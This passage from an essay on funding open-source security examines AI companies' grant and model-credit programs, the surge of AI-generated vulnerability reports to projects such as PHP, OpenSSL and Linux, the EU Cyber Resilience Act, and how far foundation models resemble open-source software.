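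The list also shows that some money arrived before the public knew of any danger. The Linux Foundation had given $183,500 since June 2026, and the PHP Foundation added two people to work on security, one in July and one in September. It says that without its funding it could not have put several people on the repair full time. Chainguard, a software security company, was among the new donors in October and gave $50,000. That is much more than the $9,000 OpenSSL received in its worst week, but it would not pay an experienced engineer for a year, and it is too early to know whether Chainguard will give again.

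### What the current funds offer

AI companies have become some of the largest supporters of open-source security. They give some cash, but much more of their support is access to their own models.

| Program | Who pays | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, March 2026 | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million | Help maintainers deal with security reports |
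| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, since 2024 | GitHub and its partners | $1.25 million at launch | Small grants and training |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, since 2022 | German taxpayers | More than €20 million by late 2024 | Maintenance and security work |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in model credits, $4 million in donations | Find and fix flaws with Claude Mythos |
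| Daybreak | OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidized access | Help defenders with few resources use OpenAI's models |

A credit for model access is worth less to a maintainer than the same amount in cash, because it cannot pay a developer's rent. It also costs the AI company less than its face value, since the company charges more for its models than it spends on running them. If a maintainer's main problem is that nobody has time to write and check fixes, $100,000 of model access may achieve less than $50,000 of salary.

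The programs get results. In 2025 Alpha-Omega put $5.8 million into 14 projects and completed more than 60 audits and other security engagements, according to OpenSSF (2026). OpenSSF also counts 52 vulnerabilities fixed across critical projects that year. GitHub reported in August 2025 that the first 71 projects in its fund had fixed more than 1,100 problems that GitHub's scanner had flagged. These numbers are hard to compare because a flaw like PHP2Shell can matter more than a thousand minor ones, and they don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

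A 2024 Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou gives the best-known estimate of what open source is worth. The paper estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source software from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion. If every firm that uses it had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion. The paper also estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist.

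The $12.5 million in grants equals about 0.3 percent of the smaller figure and a little over a millionth of the larger one. These ratios aren't a good guide to how much anybody should spend, even though they make the funding look far too low. A bridge that saves drivers $1 billion doesn't need $1 billion of inspections. As in the example with 4,000 deployers, the right amount to spend depends on how much loss the next dollar of testing or repair would prevent, which the Harvard estimate doesn't measure.

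### From finding flaws to fixing them

Because of AI, a fund can no longer reasonably assume that finding a serious flaw is the difficult part. At first AI mostly produced bad reports, and in January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty because so many were worthless. The reports then got better, but their number became a problem. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

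If a developer needs four hours to check each message (an assumed figure), checking would rise from 36 hours a month to 280, which is more than one person can work and doesn't include any time for repairs. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

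PHP's team had a similar experience. According to the PHP Foundation, the team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and late October. It also handled over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated earlier ones or described problems it couldn't reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that AI helps sort the reports, but the team doesn't give a verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem.

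The danger has probably grown less than the number of reports. The US vulnerability database added 86,533 entries in 2026 up to October 25, compared with 48,151 in all of 2025. Over almost the same period, the US government added only 272 entries to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community. But a maintainer who receives 70 reports still has to read them to find the dangerous one.

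This changes what a fund should pay for. When the $12.5 million was announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed help sorting and processing reports. In September, the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after much of the JavaScript world's software, started an industry-backed program that pays for vulnerability coordination and maintainer support as well as bounties. According to the OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*, Germany's agency is funding research into whether developers can safely fix some lower-risk flaws in public, as they would any other bug. If they can, maintainers could avoid the work of keeping those fixes secret.

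About 20 organizations, including the main AI and cloud companies, have also promised to coordinate their work through a Linux Foundation project. In Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from June 2026, they admit that if dozens of companies scanned the same code and each filed a report, they would "bury the maintainers under noise". They promise to contribute engineers or pay for them, and to repair critical packages that nobody maintains. The letter gives no sums, so it will be hard to hold any signatory to its promise.

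IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to a different project, Lightwell, which focuses on Red Hat's business customers. That is 400 times the March grants, although the two sums cover different kinds of work. Companies seem much more willing to spend on security they can sell than on security they have to give away, as one would expect from the economics of public goods.

### Should corporations pay?

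Two days after the PHP repairs came out, the digital rights group EFF argued that corporations should give open-source projects money and people. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) called the PHP emergency a perfect example of why. The argument is mainly that this support would be fair and prudent, because companies profit from the software and would suffer if it failed, while the volunteers who maintain it get little in return.

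The EFF did not propose an amount, a fund or any way to make companies contribute, as the anoni.net article points out. Even a company that fully agrees with the EFF still has the free rider's reason to wait for others to contribute. The PHP Foundation is more specific about who should help, naming companies that build products with PHP, hosting and cloud providers, Linux distributors, and governments. Hosting providers seem the most promising of these, because they already bill the small firms that would never send a donation.

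The EFF also says a few volunteers maintain PHP in their free time, whereas the foundation says that developers it pays do most of the security work. PHP2Shell happened at a project that had professional staff, a successful audit and corporate sponsors, so money alone was not enough. A faster way of choosing between imperfect repairs might have saved more time than another audit.

Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* raises another objection, that the deeper problem is websites running old, unsupported versions of PHP. The EFF counted more than 33 million websites still running vulnerable versions after the fixes were released. Some were probably safe, because Linux distributors often add a fix to an older release without changing the version number. But funding PHP's developers won't protect a website whose owner never installs the update.

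A shared solution could be cheap. Ten cents a year from each of those 33 million websites would raise $3.3 million, more than PHP's ten largest organizational donors gave in almost five years. Asking each owner separately would cost more than it raised, so someone who already bills them would have to collect the money.

People close to the projects aren't confident that this will happen. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, told Politico that he is "a bit pessimistic" and worries that people won't care enough to act. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) excerpts the interview.

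### How the Cyber Resilience Act divides the duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the legal burden on companies that sell products rather than on people who give code away. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is responsible for the security of the whole product. It must check the product's components, including open-source ones, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and, if it writes a fix, share the code where appropriate.

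The act sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The PHP Foundation would probably be one. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and, depending on its role, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It can't be fined for breaking these rules, while a manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. A volunteer who publishes code without making a business of it has no duties under the act.

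The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of the others start in December 2027, so it's too early to know how manufacturers will respond. The act does not make them pay the maintainers of the open-source components they use. A manufacturer that has to support a product for five years has a good reason to pay them anyway, but it could instead hire its own engineers, or replace the free component with one bought from a company that handles the paperwork.

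A commercial plugin vendor would probably count as a manufacturer and have to examine the free code inside its product. The act would most likely not cover a foundation model that the vendor rents and the plugin reaches over the internet, because it generally covers online services only when they are part of the manufacturer's own product.

### How far foundation models resemble open source

One flaw in a foundation model or in PHP can reach an enormous number of small firms. Most other conditions differ, and an open-weight model falls somewhere between PHP and a closed model.

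| | PHP | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Donations and grants | Customers' fees and investors | Its maker's other income, or companies that host it |
| Who can inspect it | Anyone | Outsiders can mostly just use it, unless its owner allows more | Anyone, though often without the training data |
| Who can change it | Anyone, in their own copy | Its owner | Anyone, in their own copy |
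| How a repair reaches users | Each host or website updates | The owner updates its servers | Each user or host replaces its copy |

The owner of a closed model doesn't need a rescue fund, because it has engineers to read reports and customers whose fees can cover testing. Its situation is not really like that of OpenSSL, where one employee looked after software used by 70 percent of the web. But having money doesn't make a company pay for benefits that go to others. The 13 companies that rescued OpenSSL already depended on it years before Heartbleed and could have afforded to fund it then. A model provider loses more from a flaw than any one of them did, since its own name is on the product, but it still doesn't bear most of its customers' losses.

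Closed code makes outside testing less productive. Calif said that knowing PHP's history mattered more to its discovery than its choice of AI model. The company behind a closed model keeps most of the equivalent knowledge to itself, such as how it trained the model and which attacks worked before. A pooled fund testing such a model would get much more for its money if it first negotiated access to some of this knowledge.

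Outsiders can't repair a closed model either. After Heartbleed, developers unhappy with OpenSSL copied its code and started a cleaner version called LibreSSL. Nobody can do that when a model provider ignores a flaw, so a fund for testing closed models needs another way to get flaws repaired, such as setting a deadline for publishing them or complaining to a regulator. The Akrites method of sending engineers would achieve little without the owner's consent.

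A single owner has an advantage because it can choose between imperfect repairs without waiting for a consensus. PHP's developers feared that repairs would break old programs. Similarly, a provider that trains its model to distrust instructions in documents may find that the model also ignores harmless ones, such as a traveler's request in a PDF for a vegetarian meal. The provider can decide to accept that drawback, but customers who have chosen to stay on an older version of the model may remain exposed, like websites that don't update PHP.

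### Lessons for plugins and open-weight models

The open-source record applies better to the free software around the models than to the models themselves. Many chatbot plugins, and some of the open-source tools that test chatbots, have small teams and many users who pay nothing. As scanning gets cheaper, these projects could easily receive more reports of flaws than they can handle. A fund that pays to test them should set aside money for repairs before testing starts. If a fund spends all of a $50,000 budget for a free plugin on finding flaws, the plugin's only developer may just have more of them to fix at the weekend.

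The timing of funding also matters. Companies pledged millions within months of Heartbleed and Log4Shell, disasters that smaller, regular payments might have prevented. PHP already had paid developers when Calif's report arrived in August, including one who had joined in July to handle security reports. An AI fund that waited for a disaster like Heartbleed to hit chatbots would have to recruit its experts at the same time as everyone else, and would probably have to pay them more.

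Companies that host open-weight models are in much the same position as those that host PHP, since they earn money from software they didn't make. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests a way to divide the work. The host or the commercial plugin vendor would have to test what it sells, report flaws to the model's maker and share any fix.

Sharing a repair is harder for a model than for PHP, though. A software patch may change ten lines of code, which other people can usually read and apply to their own versions. Retraining a model can change billions of numbers, so a repair to the original may not work on the thousands of versions adapted from it. The fund might have to repair the most popular versions separately and publish the training examples so that others could repair theirs.

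Somebody also has to continue this work after a model's maker has moved on to the next one. Akrites has promised to be the "maintainer of last resort" for critical open-source packages. An old open-weight model that thousands of websites still use to answer customers may need one too, and its maintainer would need expensive computing power as well as a salary.
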